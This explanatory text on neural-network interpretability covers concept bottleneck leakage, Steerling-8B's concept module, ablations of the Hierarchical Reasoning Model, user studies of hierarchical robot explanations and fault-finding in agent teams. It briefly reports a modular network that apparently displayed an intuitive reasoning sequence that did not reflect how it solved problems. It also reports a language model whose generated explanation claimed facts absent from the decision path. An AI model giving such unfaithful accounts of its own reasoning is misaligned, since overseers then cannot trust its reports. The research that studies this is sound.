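Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared "soft" models, which pass on scores, with "hard" ones, which pass on only yes or no. They counted a bird's attributes as correct only if the model got all 112 right:

| Model | All attributes correct | Species correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
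| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first two models predict attributes equally well, but the joint model's species accuracy is ten points higher. Little of this gain comes from f adapting to g's mistakes, because f can also adapt in a sequential model, which reached only 73.9%. Checking concept accuracy would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

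At λ = 0.01, attribute accuracy falls sharply while species accuracy hardly changes. The model gets all 112 attributes right in only 0.1% of photographs, far below the other models. This measure is strict, since even a model that gets each attribute right 97% of the time would get all 112 right in only 0.97^112, or about 3%, of photographs if its mistakes were independent.

The comparison in the table somewhat favors the hard models. In both the soft independent model and the hard one, g learns from the attributes alone, so leakage can't explain the gap between their scores of 48% and 68%. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, which may account for much of the gap. The hard models also had a more flexible second part.

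The models differed more clearly when the researchers replaced estimated concepts with true ones. They tested this on the bird task and on a hospital task, which was to predict an early-warning score from patients' vital signs. Soft joint and soft sequential models quickly lost accuracy and still made mistakes after every concept was correct, while hard models and soft independent ones improved. Koh and colleagues had found that sequential models benefited from such corrections, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on details such as how experimenters insert a true value into a model that expects a score.

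### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to round the scores. A hard model turns 0.51 and 0.58 into the same yes, so the scores can no longer carry the sparrow code. On birds, this lowered accuracy by about three percentage points compared with the best leaky model. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the loss by predicting attributes in sequence, each with access to the earlier ones, so that a yes for "fur" can make "scales" less likely. Their model took about 4.6 hours to train, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. It also draws 200 possible lists of attributes for each picture and averages the answers, so the full explanation of a prediction includes all 200 lists.

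Rounding removes fine gradations, but a long enough list of yes-or-no values can still carry unintended information. In the experiment with random dividing planes, 100 meaningless hard concepts were enough to distinguish odd from even digits 78.3% of the time.

Margeloiu and colleagues favour independent training. f never receives g's scores during training, so it cannot learn to read a code in them. In Koh's experiments, independent training was four percentage points less accurate than joint training on birds and only slightly worse on knees. Independent training does not prevent concept values from tracking the wrong part of the picture.

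If the list of concepts is too short for the task, neither remedy helps, because the model has no legitimate way to pass on the information the concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues added a channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values, which restored accuracy to the level of the leaky models while keeping the named concepts free of leaked information. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel might carry information about the concept a person is trying to edit, but corrections still worked in Havasi's experiments.

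The channel's contents may be unreadable, so its users need to know how much passes through it. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score:

C = information about the answer in the named concepts / information about the answer in the concepts and the input together

A score of 1 means the input adds nothing beyond the concepts. Both datasets score 1 with the full list of concepts and lower when the researchers omit some. Operators can also switch the channel off, so they can choose in each case between a complete explanation and a more accurate answer.

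Other designs instead give each concept more capacity. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector rather than a single score. This improves accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that the vectors may leak more information. The trade-off is much the same as the one between words and learned vectors in a robot.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list with a written description. A model that processes images and text writes a caption, and a classifier that receives only the caption decides what the picture shows. They call this leakage-free by construction. The classifier does have no other access to the picture, but the caption's wording could still leak information. For example, a captioning model might habitually write "little" for one species and "small" for another, and the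 classifier could learn from that.

Leakage can be useful to developers. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if concept scores predict the answer much better than their yes-or-no versions, the concept list probably lacks something important, and experts can look for it.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Birders have a checklist of attributes, but no short checklist covers everything people write about. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck may discard information the task needs. One answer is to use a very long list of concepts and add a channel for information the list misses. The company Guide Labs took this approach in an 8-billion-parameter model it released in February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company says the model can trace any piece of text it generates to concepts people can understand.

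Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs built it. Software labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as sports to matters of style such as sarcasm. For each position in a text, most of the network works as usual and produces a vector h. Just before the output, a concept module splits this vector into three parts:

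h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of contributions from named concepts, u is the sum from a much larger set of concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The last step, which scores every possible next token, is linear, so each score is also the exact sum of three parts.

The parts add up exactly whatever the named concepts contain, because the remainder is defined as h − k − u. The exactness therefore doesn't show how much of a score comes from named concepts. A token's score of 10 could consist of 9 from named concepts and 1 from the other two parts, or the reverse, and the split would be exact either way. Guide Labs's claim in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" is too strong, because two of the three paths have no human label when training ends.

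How much bypasses the named concepts therefore depends on both u and ε. Training randomly drops the remainder, ε, to discourage the model from relying on it, and Guide Labs describes ε on its download page as a "small correction term". Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models route more of their predictions through concepts and less through the remainder. This is encouraging, but a contribution that moves from ε to u is still unnamed, so the important figure is the share that comes from k alone.

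Some of the unnamed concepts had meanings that people could recognize. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. People had to work out these meanings after training, and Madsen and colleagues consider that kind of interpretation unreliable in other models.

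Raters partially checked the concept names by looking at each concept's characteristic words and scoring possible names from 1 to 5. The software's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, but it doesn't show what else the corresponding number encodes inside the trained model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this gap with the example of a "sports" value that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of such a value would be correct even though its label would be incomplete.

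Steerling's concept values are soft scores, the kind in which Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage. The labels also apply to whole passages instead of single tokens. If k_t is a concept's score at token t, the model's estimate that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

1 − (1 − k_1) × (1 − k_2) × … × (1 − k_n)

A score of 0.95 at one token and zero elsewhere fits the label as well as a score of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens, since 1 − 0.98^150 is also about 0.95. Training therefore only loosely constrains the individual scores, which are the values a person reads and edits.

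The concept module seems to reduce performance only modestly, though the figures come from the company. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. A better test compared models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the module caused a small loss that did not grow with scale.

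Guide Labs also uses the concepts for control. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), it takes a prompt that leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices, identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, because each named concept's contribution is part of a token's score, but removing that contribution may not change the output. Suppose the token "fuse" has a score of 8, of which 3 come from a named concept for explosives, 4 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Suppressing the named concept leaves a score of 5, and the model will still write "fuse" if every other token scores lower.

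Even a complete explanation of the score would cover only the last step. The concept module shows that "explosives" contributed to a token, but the billions of parameters before it determine why that concept was active. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claim to particular questions about an output, not every neuron in the network.

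## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: testing whether two named levels matter

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network that solves puzzles with two modules, each named for the job its designers expected it to do. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "high-level" module for slow, abstract planning and a "low-level" module for fast, detailed computation. The team, most of whom work at Sapient Intelligence in Singapore, took the idea from the brain, where different areas work at different speeds.

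Unlike a concept bottleneck model, HRM is not trained on examples of what its modules' names describe, so those names are guesses about what the modules will learn. HRM also reasons by changing rows of numbers rather than writing a chain of thought, so a person who wants to follow or redirect its reasoning has to know what those numbers represent.

### Two cycles, step by step

Each module has a state, a set of numbers that it keeps and updates. Let L_i and H_i be the low-level and high-level states after step i, and let x be the puzzle in numerical form. The low-level module updates its state at every step:

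L_i = f_L(L_(i−1), H_(i−1), x)

The high-level module updates its state only when i is a multiple of T, and otherwise leaves it unchanged:

H_i = f_H(H_(i−1), L_i)

With T = 3, two cycles take six steps:

| Step | Low-level state | High-level state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L_1 = f_L(L_0, H_0, x) | H_0 |
| 2 | L_2 = f_L(L_1, H_0, x) | H_0 |
| 3 | L_3 = f_L(L_2, H_0, x) | H_3 = f_H(H_0, L_3) |
| 4 | L_4 = f_L(L_3, H_3, x) | H_3 |
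| 5 | L_5 = f_L(L_4, H_3, x) | H_3 |
| 6 | L_6 = f_L(L_5, H_3, x) | H_6 = f_H(H_3, L_6) |

An output component then turns H_6 into an answer. In the equations, a high-level update gives the low-level module a new high-level state but leaves the low-level state intact, so step 4 starts from L_3. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that each high-level update resets the low-level module.

The published model uses two cycles of two steps. An outer loop repeats this pass up to 16 times for each puzzle, starting each time from the states the previous pass produced. During training, the software compares the model's answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the network.

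The two modules have the same internal design and size, but the code runs them at different frequencies and gives the puzzle directly only to the low-level module. The code also takes the answer only from the high-level module's state.

### The scores, as claimed and as checked

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on hard Sudokus, on finding the shortest path through mazes of 30 by 30 cells, and on ARC-AGI. In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. HRM has 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples.

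The abstract reports "nearly perfect performance" on Sudokus and mazes, which overstates what the model achieved with so few examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives the team's own results: with 1,000 training puzzles, the model solved 55.0% of Sudokus and 74.5% of mazes. The near-perfect Sudoku result came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. The chain-of-thought models in the comparison solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. On the first version of ARC-AGI, HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

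ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, checked HRM's ARC-AGI result on 100 tasks that outsiders had not seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on these tasks and 2% on the benchmark's harder second version. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model but did not consider the 2% meaningful progress. The 32% score has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance may explain part of the drop from 40.3%.

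In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues later retrained HRM in their own software and obtained 50.0% on Sudokus, 71.1% on mazes and 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. The model therefore works about as well as the detailed results suggested, but researchers dispute whether its two levels are the reason.

### Removing the hierarchy

ARC Prize replaced both modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the method. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the difference.

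The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Much of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when tested with only one.

ARC Prize also found that most of HRM's score came from training on the example pairs of the test tasks. When HRM solves a new grid, it receives an identifier for the task instead of these examples, and it must have learned in training which rule the identifier stands for. It therefore can't attempt a task whose identifier is new to it. The designers told ARC Prize that supplying the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets, but that identifiers did better with so little data. Their reported comments don't address the comparison with a transformer.

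*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) tested a version of the model without the high-level module. The low-level module was enlarged from four neural-network layers to eight, so the total number of layers stayed the same. This version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, kept the two states but used a single network to update both. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has only two neural-network layers. It updates one state six times and then the other once. The same network can do both jobs because the puzzle is part of its input only when it updates the first state. Variants of TRM, each trained on 1,000 Sudokus, gave these results:

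| Version | Sudokus solved |
| --- | --- |
| One network, two states | 87.4% |
| Two networks, two states | 82.4% |
| One network, seven states | 77.6% |
| One network, one state | 71.9% |
| One network, two states, HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

The shortcut in the fifth row explains most of TRM's lead. To save memory, HRM traces an error back only through the last update of each module, while TRM traces it through all seven updates of the last cycle. When TRM used HRM's shortcut, it did barely better than HRM.

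The table suggests that adding a second state raises the score and adding a second network lowers it, but the version with two networks also had twice as many parameters. Its lower score may come from its size, because a larger network can more easily memorise 1,000 puzzles instead of learning how to solve them. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared one shared network with two separate networks of the same total size. The shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while the separate networks did slightly better on Sudokus and on predicting the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. The two designs were almost equal on arithmetic puzzles.

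TRM also beat HRM on mazes, with 85.3%, and on ARC-AGI-1, with 44.6%. The TRM paper won first place in ARC Prize's paper awards. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) cautions that it is unclear how much of TRM's performance on that benchmark comes from its architecture.

### What the two states contain

An ablation that leaves the score unchanged shows that the task doesn't require a hierarchy, but not what the two modules do in a model that has them. The high-level module might well hold a plan even if a flat network can plan equally well another way.

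Wang and colleagues offered indirect evidence that the names "high-level" and "low-level" fit the two states. They measured how many independent directions each state varied in while the model solved 100 Sudokus. Their measure, the participation ratio, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 50 if it is spread evenly over 50. In the trained model, it was about 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level one, while in an untrained copy both were close to 41. They compared this result with mouse brains, where activity in higher areas also varies in more directions than activity in lower ones.

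So training does make the two modules different, but planning isn't the only possible explanation. A state that stores the answers to 100 different Sudokus has to vary in many ways whether or not it contains a plan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave open whether the model needs this difference.

Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed a simpler reading, in which the high-level state is the current answer and the low-level state is working memory, much like a chain of thought. The design supports the first half of this reading well, because the software takes the answer from the high-level state after every pass and training rewards that answer for being correct. Nothing similar in the design ties the high-level state to planning.

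Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the states by changing them while the published models were running. On Sudokus, the results fit the reading of the high-level state as an answer that improves from pass to pass:

- When the researchers stopped the high-level state from changing after the first pass, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 percentage points. Stopping the low-level state made almost no difference.
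- When they inserted a high-level state from a later pass into an earlier one, accuracy rose slightly.
- When they inserted the high-level state from another puzzle, the output moved towards that puzzle's clues and even overwrote some of the digits given in the original.

HRM still needs the low-level state, because setting either state to zero on every pass did about the same damage.

The division of work was different on mazes. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze at any pass from the fifth onward lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last pass, when the software reads the answer. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the unfinished path. An overseer who trusted the names would have looked for the route in the high-level module, and changing that module's state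 halfway through would mostly have failed to redirect the route.

Reading information out of a state turned out to be a poor guide to its role. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple detectors, called linear probes, to tell from a state whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule. The detectors were right about 88% of the time with either state. A linear probe works by measuring a state along one direction, so the researchers could erase that direction and leave the rest of the state intact. If v is the state and w is the direction, with length 1, the edited state is

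v − (v · w) w

This changed HRM's answers no more than erasing a random direction did. The information was present, but HRM apparently did not depend on the part the probe had read.

Rodrigues and Kang nonetheless see a benefit in the hierarchy. They don't credit the two levels with HRM's performance, because a flat model with repeated passes was slightly more accurate on Sudokus. But two separate states give researchers two places to intervene, and the interventions had clearly different effects. This helps researchers study the model, although they have to find out what each state does for each kind of puzzle. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) treated both modules as one repeated update for most of their analysis.

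### How to test for planning

The structural labels "slow" and "fast" describe how the system is built, and anyone can check them by reading the code or counting updates. The functional labels "planning" and "detail" describe what a part contributes to the result and, like Wentworth's variable names, need an experiment that could prove them wrong.

Researchers would first have to define a plan precisely enough to predict what should happen when they change it. In a maze, the plan could be the choice between two routes. They could collect 100 mazes with upper and lower routes of equal length where HRM takes the upper one. For each maze, they would make a copy with the upper route blocked, so that HRM takes the lower one. Halfway through a run on the original maze, they would replace HRM's high-level state with the one from its run on the copy.

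If the high-level module holds the plan, HRM should now draw a complete lower route in nearly every maze. Swapping the low-level state instead should leave the upper route in place, with errors in a few cells at most. If only the low-level swap changes the route, the modules' names are reversed. If both swaps change it, the plan is not confined to one module.

The researchers would also need a control, such as a state from a copy of the maze that differs only in an irrelevant wall, to check that swapping states does no damage by itself. They would need to repeat the test at several passes and on other puzzles, since Rodrigues and Kang found that the two levels' roles depend on both. Rodrigues and Kang's maze experiment comes close to this test, but it mainly measured whether the path stayed valid, not whether HRM adopted the other maze's route.

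If the low-level module handles details, changes to its state should mostly have local effects, and changes to the high-level state should reach further. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) change the model's internal state at one cell or object and measure whether the effect stays nearby or spreads across the grid. They point out that TRM uses the same network for both kinds of update, so any such difference in TRM must come from the states and inputs.

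### A case in which hierarchy helped

These puzzles are a narrow test of hierarchy. The model receives the whole grid at once, and the answer is never larger than 30 by 30 cells. A long text has some patterns within a phrase and others that run over many pages, so parts that work at different speeds may be more useful there.

In *Harmonic*, independent researcher Nyoma (2026) tested this with a three-level language model. The first level's memory fades quickly, the third's fades slowly, and the second's fades at a rate in between. When Nyoma gave all three levels the same range of speeds, the model's prediction error on a collection of Wikipedia articles rose from 8.178 to 8.679. Nyoma repeated a separate test with five random starting points, and the results had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the increase of about 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

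The comparison may still overstate the benefit. Mamba, an existing design without these levels, had an error of 8.290, so the version with equal speeds was a rather weak flat model. The models were also small, and at around 100 million parameters an ordinary transformer did better than Harmonic on short texts.

In Harmonic, each level passes up what it failed to predict about the level below, an idea taken from a theory of the brain. Nyoma also tested passing up the ordinary state instead. This changed the error by at most 0.022, which Nyoma considers indistinguishable from noise. Unlike the different speeds, which improved the model, the brain-inspired signal had no measurable effect.

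A later model, HRM-Text, applies HRM's two-level design to language. *LoopVL* (2026) uses the HRM-Text software to train a language model that also processes images, and notes that a comparison with a flat version would require training a separate model.

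## HiBRIDGE: do people understand a hierarchical model better than a flat one?

The tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model measured scores and internal states but involved no users, so they don't show whether people understand a system better when it reaches a decision in named steps. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) studied this in *HiBRIDGE* with a robot that takes part in group conversations. They built flat and hierarchical versions of the network that controls what the robot says, and showed people explanations of both.

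### Ten options at once or three steps

The robot can address one person or the whole group, and it has five kinds of utterance. A question or a statement opens a topic, while an acknowledgement, a follow-up question or an answer continues one. The network chooses among the ten combinations of addressee and utterance type using a record of the last six turns and running totals of who has spoken to whom. Before that, a separate network decides whether the robot should speak.

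The flat version gives each of the ten combinations a probability and picks the highest. The hierarchical version used with people has three steps: whom to address, whether to open or continue a topic, and which kind of utterance to use. It multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the path with the highest product, rather than settling the steps one after another as a person might. Suppose it gives "whole group" 0.6, "continue" 0.45 and, if it continues, "follow-up" 0.8. That path gets 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.216. If opening a topic has a probability of 0.55, split evenly between a question and a statement, each of those paths gets 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.165. The robot therefore asks a follow-up question, even though opening a topic was more probable at the second step.

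The step names are better supported than "high-level" and "low-level" were in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because training compares each step's output with a labelled answer. But each later step also receives the full input and a row of numbers from the previous step, so leakage is possible.

The hierarchy had no significant effect on how well the networks predicted the robot's behaviour in three sets of recorded conversations, from a shopping mall, a memory clinic and a negotiation game. A Bayesian design, in which each adjustable number in the network has a range of plausible values instead of a single value, did improve the predictions. The flat Bayesian network's first choice was right in 64.0%, 80.2% and 67.8% of cases, compared with 63.2%, 78.6% and 67.1% for the better of two hierarchical Bayesian networks.

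### From a decision path to a paragraph

Neither network produces reasons that people can read, so Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees to the networks' predictions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a result. The researchers used one tree for the flat network and one for each kind of decision in the hierarchical network.

In one hierarchical example, the left participant, the right participant and the robot have just spoken in that order, and the robot now asks the whole group a follow-up question. Three trees lead to this result. Their totals are given in standard deviations from the average.

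1. Five tests lead to "whole group". One finds that the third-latest turn was addressed to everyone, and another that people have spoken to the right participant a lot (1.163, just above the limit of 1.065).
2. Eight tests lead to "continue". Among other things, the right participant spoke second to last and has talked more than average (0.595, against a limit of −0.009).
3. Six tests lead to "follow-up". For example, the latest turn was neither a follow-up nor a factual question, and it was short enough.

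OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then turned the 19 tests into two short paragraphs, one about whom the robot addressed and one about what it said. Its instructions were to use at most two factors. According to the generated text, the robot had spoken to both participants at once a little earlier. But the path shows only that somebody had addressed the group, and the order of speakers suggests it was the left participant. The text also states that addressing both people kept attention shared, but no test on the path concerns that purpose.

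Even an accurate summary of the path would describe the trees, which copy the networks' choices without using their internal workings. Nigro and colleagues don't report how often the trees and the networks agree. Perfect agreement still wouldn't show that they use the same information. In a conversation between two people and a robot, "the right participant has talked a lot" and "the left participant has been quiet" often go together, so a tree could use one while the network relied on the other. Like the display in PARA-Drive, these explanations play no part in the decision.

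### What twenty viewers preferred and predicted

Twenty people recruited online watched 14 short clips of the robot talking with two people. For six clips, they rated an explanation of what the robot did. Four clips stopped before the robot spoke, and participants predicted whom it would address and how, using an explanation with the answer removed. For the last four, they made the same prediction without help and then compared a hierarchical and a flat explanation side by side.

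| Measure | Hierarchical | Flat | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen side by side, out of 80 judgements | 45 | 23 | Yes (p = .014) |
| Average on a standard satisfaction scale | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Average on six further questions, from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |

In the remaining side-by-side judgements, people accepted both explanations 7 times and neither 5 times. The preference for hierarchical explanations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the hierarchy may not fully explain it. GPT-5.4 had to explain the addressee and the utterance under separate headings. The hierarchical trees treat these as separate decisions, while the flat tree gives one path for both, which GPT-5.4 had to divide. The hierarchical paths may also have given GPT-5.4 more tests to choose from, since the paper's flat example, which ends in the same behaviour, has only seven.

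According to the abstract, people rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful for understanding the robot. Three of the six questions asked whether the explanation helped people understand how the robot chose whom to address, whether it helped them understand how it chose what to say, and whether they now understood its behaviour better. Nigro and colleagues planned to test each question separately, but they report only the overall average, which did not differ significantly between the hierarchical and flat explanations. The claim about helpfulness therefore rests on a small difference that could be due to chance, though the claim about preference has good support.

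Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions compared with no explanation. This result matters more than the satisfaction scores because prediction is part of interpretability. But the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Each person made only two predictions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 per kind. If people are right about half the time and the predictions are independent, the accuracy of two sets of 40 has to differ by about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant. The predictions made without an explanation were also about different clips, which may have been easier or harder.

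Nigro and colleagues suggest that the difference in satisfaction may be real but too small to detect with 20 people. They think prediction was hard because several behaviours were often plausible and because people saw too little of each model to learn how it behaved. Explanations might also make people feel they understand a model before helping them predict it. In a separate trial, 12 people talked with the robot in pairs and gave the hierarchical version higher average ratings on all six questions about its behaviour, but none of the differences was significant.

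### Easy to follow, hard to predict

Nigro and colleagues expected the hierarchy to help partly because of earlier work on modular networks. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) built a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. To determine whether there are spheres to the left of a grey block, it might use one module to find the block, another to look left of it and a third to answer. They trained one version to copy module sequences specified by experts and let another learn its own.

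People saw each step's module and the parts of the picture and question it focused on, then rated the clarity of the reasoning on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate task, they used the same kind of display to judge whether the network had answered correctly. Half of its answers were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study compared the network with MAC, which also works in steps but has no separate modules.

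| Network | Clarity | Successes and failures predicted | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular, expert sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modular, own sequences | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The version that people rated clearest was no easier to predict than MAC. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to display an intuitive sequence that didn't reflect how it solved the problem. The version with its own sequences let people predict better than chance, but its lead over MAC is within the margin of error. A clarity rating is therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test.

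### Visible workings and missed mistakes

Much larger experiments have tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's real workings. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple formula. The main experiments varied whether people could see the formula and whether it used two features or eight. The predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

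The two-feature formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. People who could see it were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. On typical apartments, people would have done better on average by following the model than by adjusting its predictions. People who were shown the eight-feature formula were worst at guessing its predictions.

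The formula fails on unusual apartments. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who saw the formula's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. This happened in both the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and the second, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

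In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and showing the model's workings no longer made a difference. In the fourth, the effect returned, but it disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment.

These experiments tested a formula rather than a layered system, and the participants were not experts. The researchers, however, could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this error. An engineer with time to study a model before its release may therefore benefit from seeing workings that would distract a user in the middle of a task.

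### One explanation for the part that failed

A modular system can reduce the distraction by explaining only the relevant part. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave a household robot a separate explainer for each of five modules, including its planner and its navigation. When someone asks why the robot did something, a selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a skill failed. If so, it calls the explainer for that module. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer.

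The researchers created 20 situations, such as leaving the robot plugged into its charger, so they knew the true cause of each. Variations in the task and the question produced 180 test cases. An explanation counted as accurate if it named the cause and contained nothing false:

| Method | Accurate | Contains something false | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected explainer | 93% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
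| All five explainers, combined by a language model | 67% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model with all the logs | 66% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |

In the charger case, the combined method found the right cause but added a fault in the plan that didn't exist. The selected explainer did better mainly because it left out such material. The selector picked the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases, but Love and colleagues had assigned each situation to a single module, so this gives little evidence about failures like the café's runaway orders, in which every part works correctly. Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations without knowing which method had produced them. No users took part, so the study shows that modules can make explanations more accurate, but not whether they help people understand the robot better.

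### Consistent features in a language model

Automatic measures of interpretability also need to be tested with people. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, compared modular and single feature dictionaries for the language model Mistral-7B. A sparse autoencoder builds these dictionaries. It is a small network that converts a model's internal numbers into a list of features, most of them inactive for any one text, and then reconstructs the original numbers from the list.

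Luthra used 200 short texts, 50 each about vision, language, reasoning and combinations of the senses. One dictionary had 1,024 features for all the texts. The modular version had four dictionaries of 256 features, one per subject, and Luthra sorted the texts by their known subject. The main measure was the overlap between the features active in two texts on the same subject:

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one

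The average overlap was 55.7% for the single dictionary and 71.1% for the modular ones. If two texts each activate 25 features and share 18, they share 18 of the 32 distinct features, or 56%. If they share 21, the overlap is 21 of 29, or 72%.

Each modular dictionary was also smaller and learned from only 50 similar texts, so its size may explain part of the gain. To control for size, Luthra trained a single dictionary with 256 features. Luthra claims in the main text that the gain in overlap holds at matched capacity, but acknowledges in the appendix that overlap was not measured for this control. The small single dictionary scored better than the large one on another measure, how strongly features concentrate in particular subjects, even though neither was divided into modules.

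High overlap doesn't show that a feature means anything to a person. A dictionary that activated the same 25 features for every text would have an overlap of 100%, but its features wouldn't distinguish one text from another. Only 6.2% of the leading features were exclusive to one subject, against about 5% with random sorting. Luthra acknowledges that the study did not check whether people can interpret the features. Researchers could check this directly by showing people the active features for a new text, without the text, and asking them what the text is about.

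## Teams of language-model agents: finding which part failed

Love and colleagues could score their robot's explanations because they had set up each failure and knew its cause. Developers who run a team of language-model agents usually have only the log of a failed task, and must work out from it which agent made the mistake. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads the current situation, chooses an action such as a web search, and receives the result.

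In a typical team, an orchestrator agent receives the user's request, divides it into smaller jobs and gives each one to another agent. Each agent has its own written role, tools and memory. The orchestrator collects the results, decides whether more work is needed and writes the final answer. Magentic-One, a team that several groups of researchers have studied, has five agents, including one that operates a web browser and one that reads local files.

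Language-model agents in a team send each other messages in ordinary language, much like the layers of the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE). ACE was an untested design, but agent teams exist and fail often, so researchers can test whether anyone can find a fault by reading the messages.

### One wrong price in six steps

Suppose the Lisbon assistant is a team of this kind, and the user wants a flight and two nights in a hotel for at most 600 euros. The log might look like this:

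| Step | Agent | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the search agent for "the price of the hotel" |
| 2 | Search agent | Opens a page with a price of 155 euros per night and reports "hotel: 155 euros" |
| 3 | Budget agent | Adds 240 euros for the flight and reports a total of 395 |
| 4 | Checking agent | Adds the two numbers again and confirms the total |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the user that the trip costs 395 euros, and the user approves |
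| 6 | Payment agent | Finds that the sellers want 550 euros, stops and reports an error |

Only the payment agent reported an error, and it did its job correctly. The budget agent's total was wrong, but its arithmetic was right for the numbers it had. A developer who keeps reading backwards will find "per night" on the web page at step 2 but in none of the later messages, so the mistake entered at that step. The search agent may not be the only cause, because the orchestrator's request was vague and the checking agent repeated a sum when it could have opened the page.

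If the user had wanted only an estimate, no agent would have reported anything. About 75% of failures in the tests of *MAESTRO* (2026) were silent in this way, with the team finishing normally and returning a plausible but unusable answer.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

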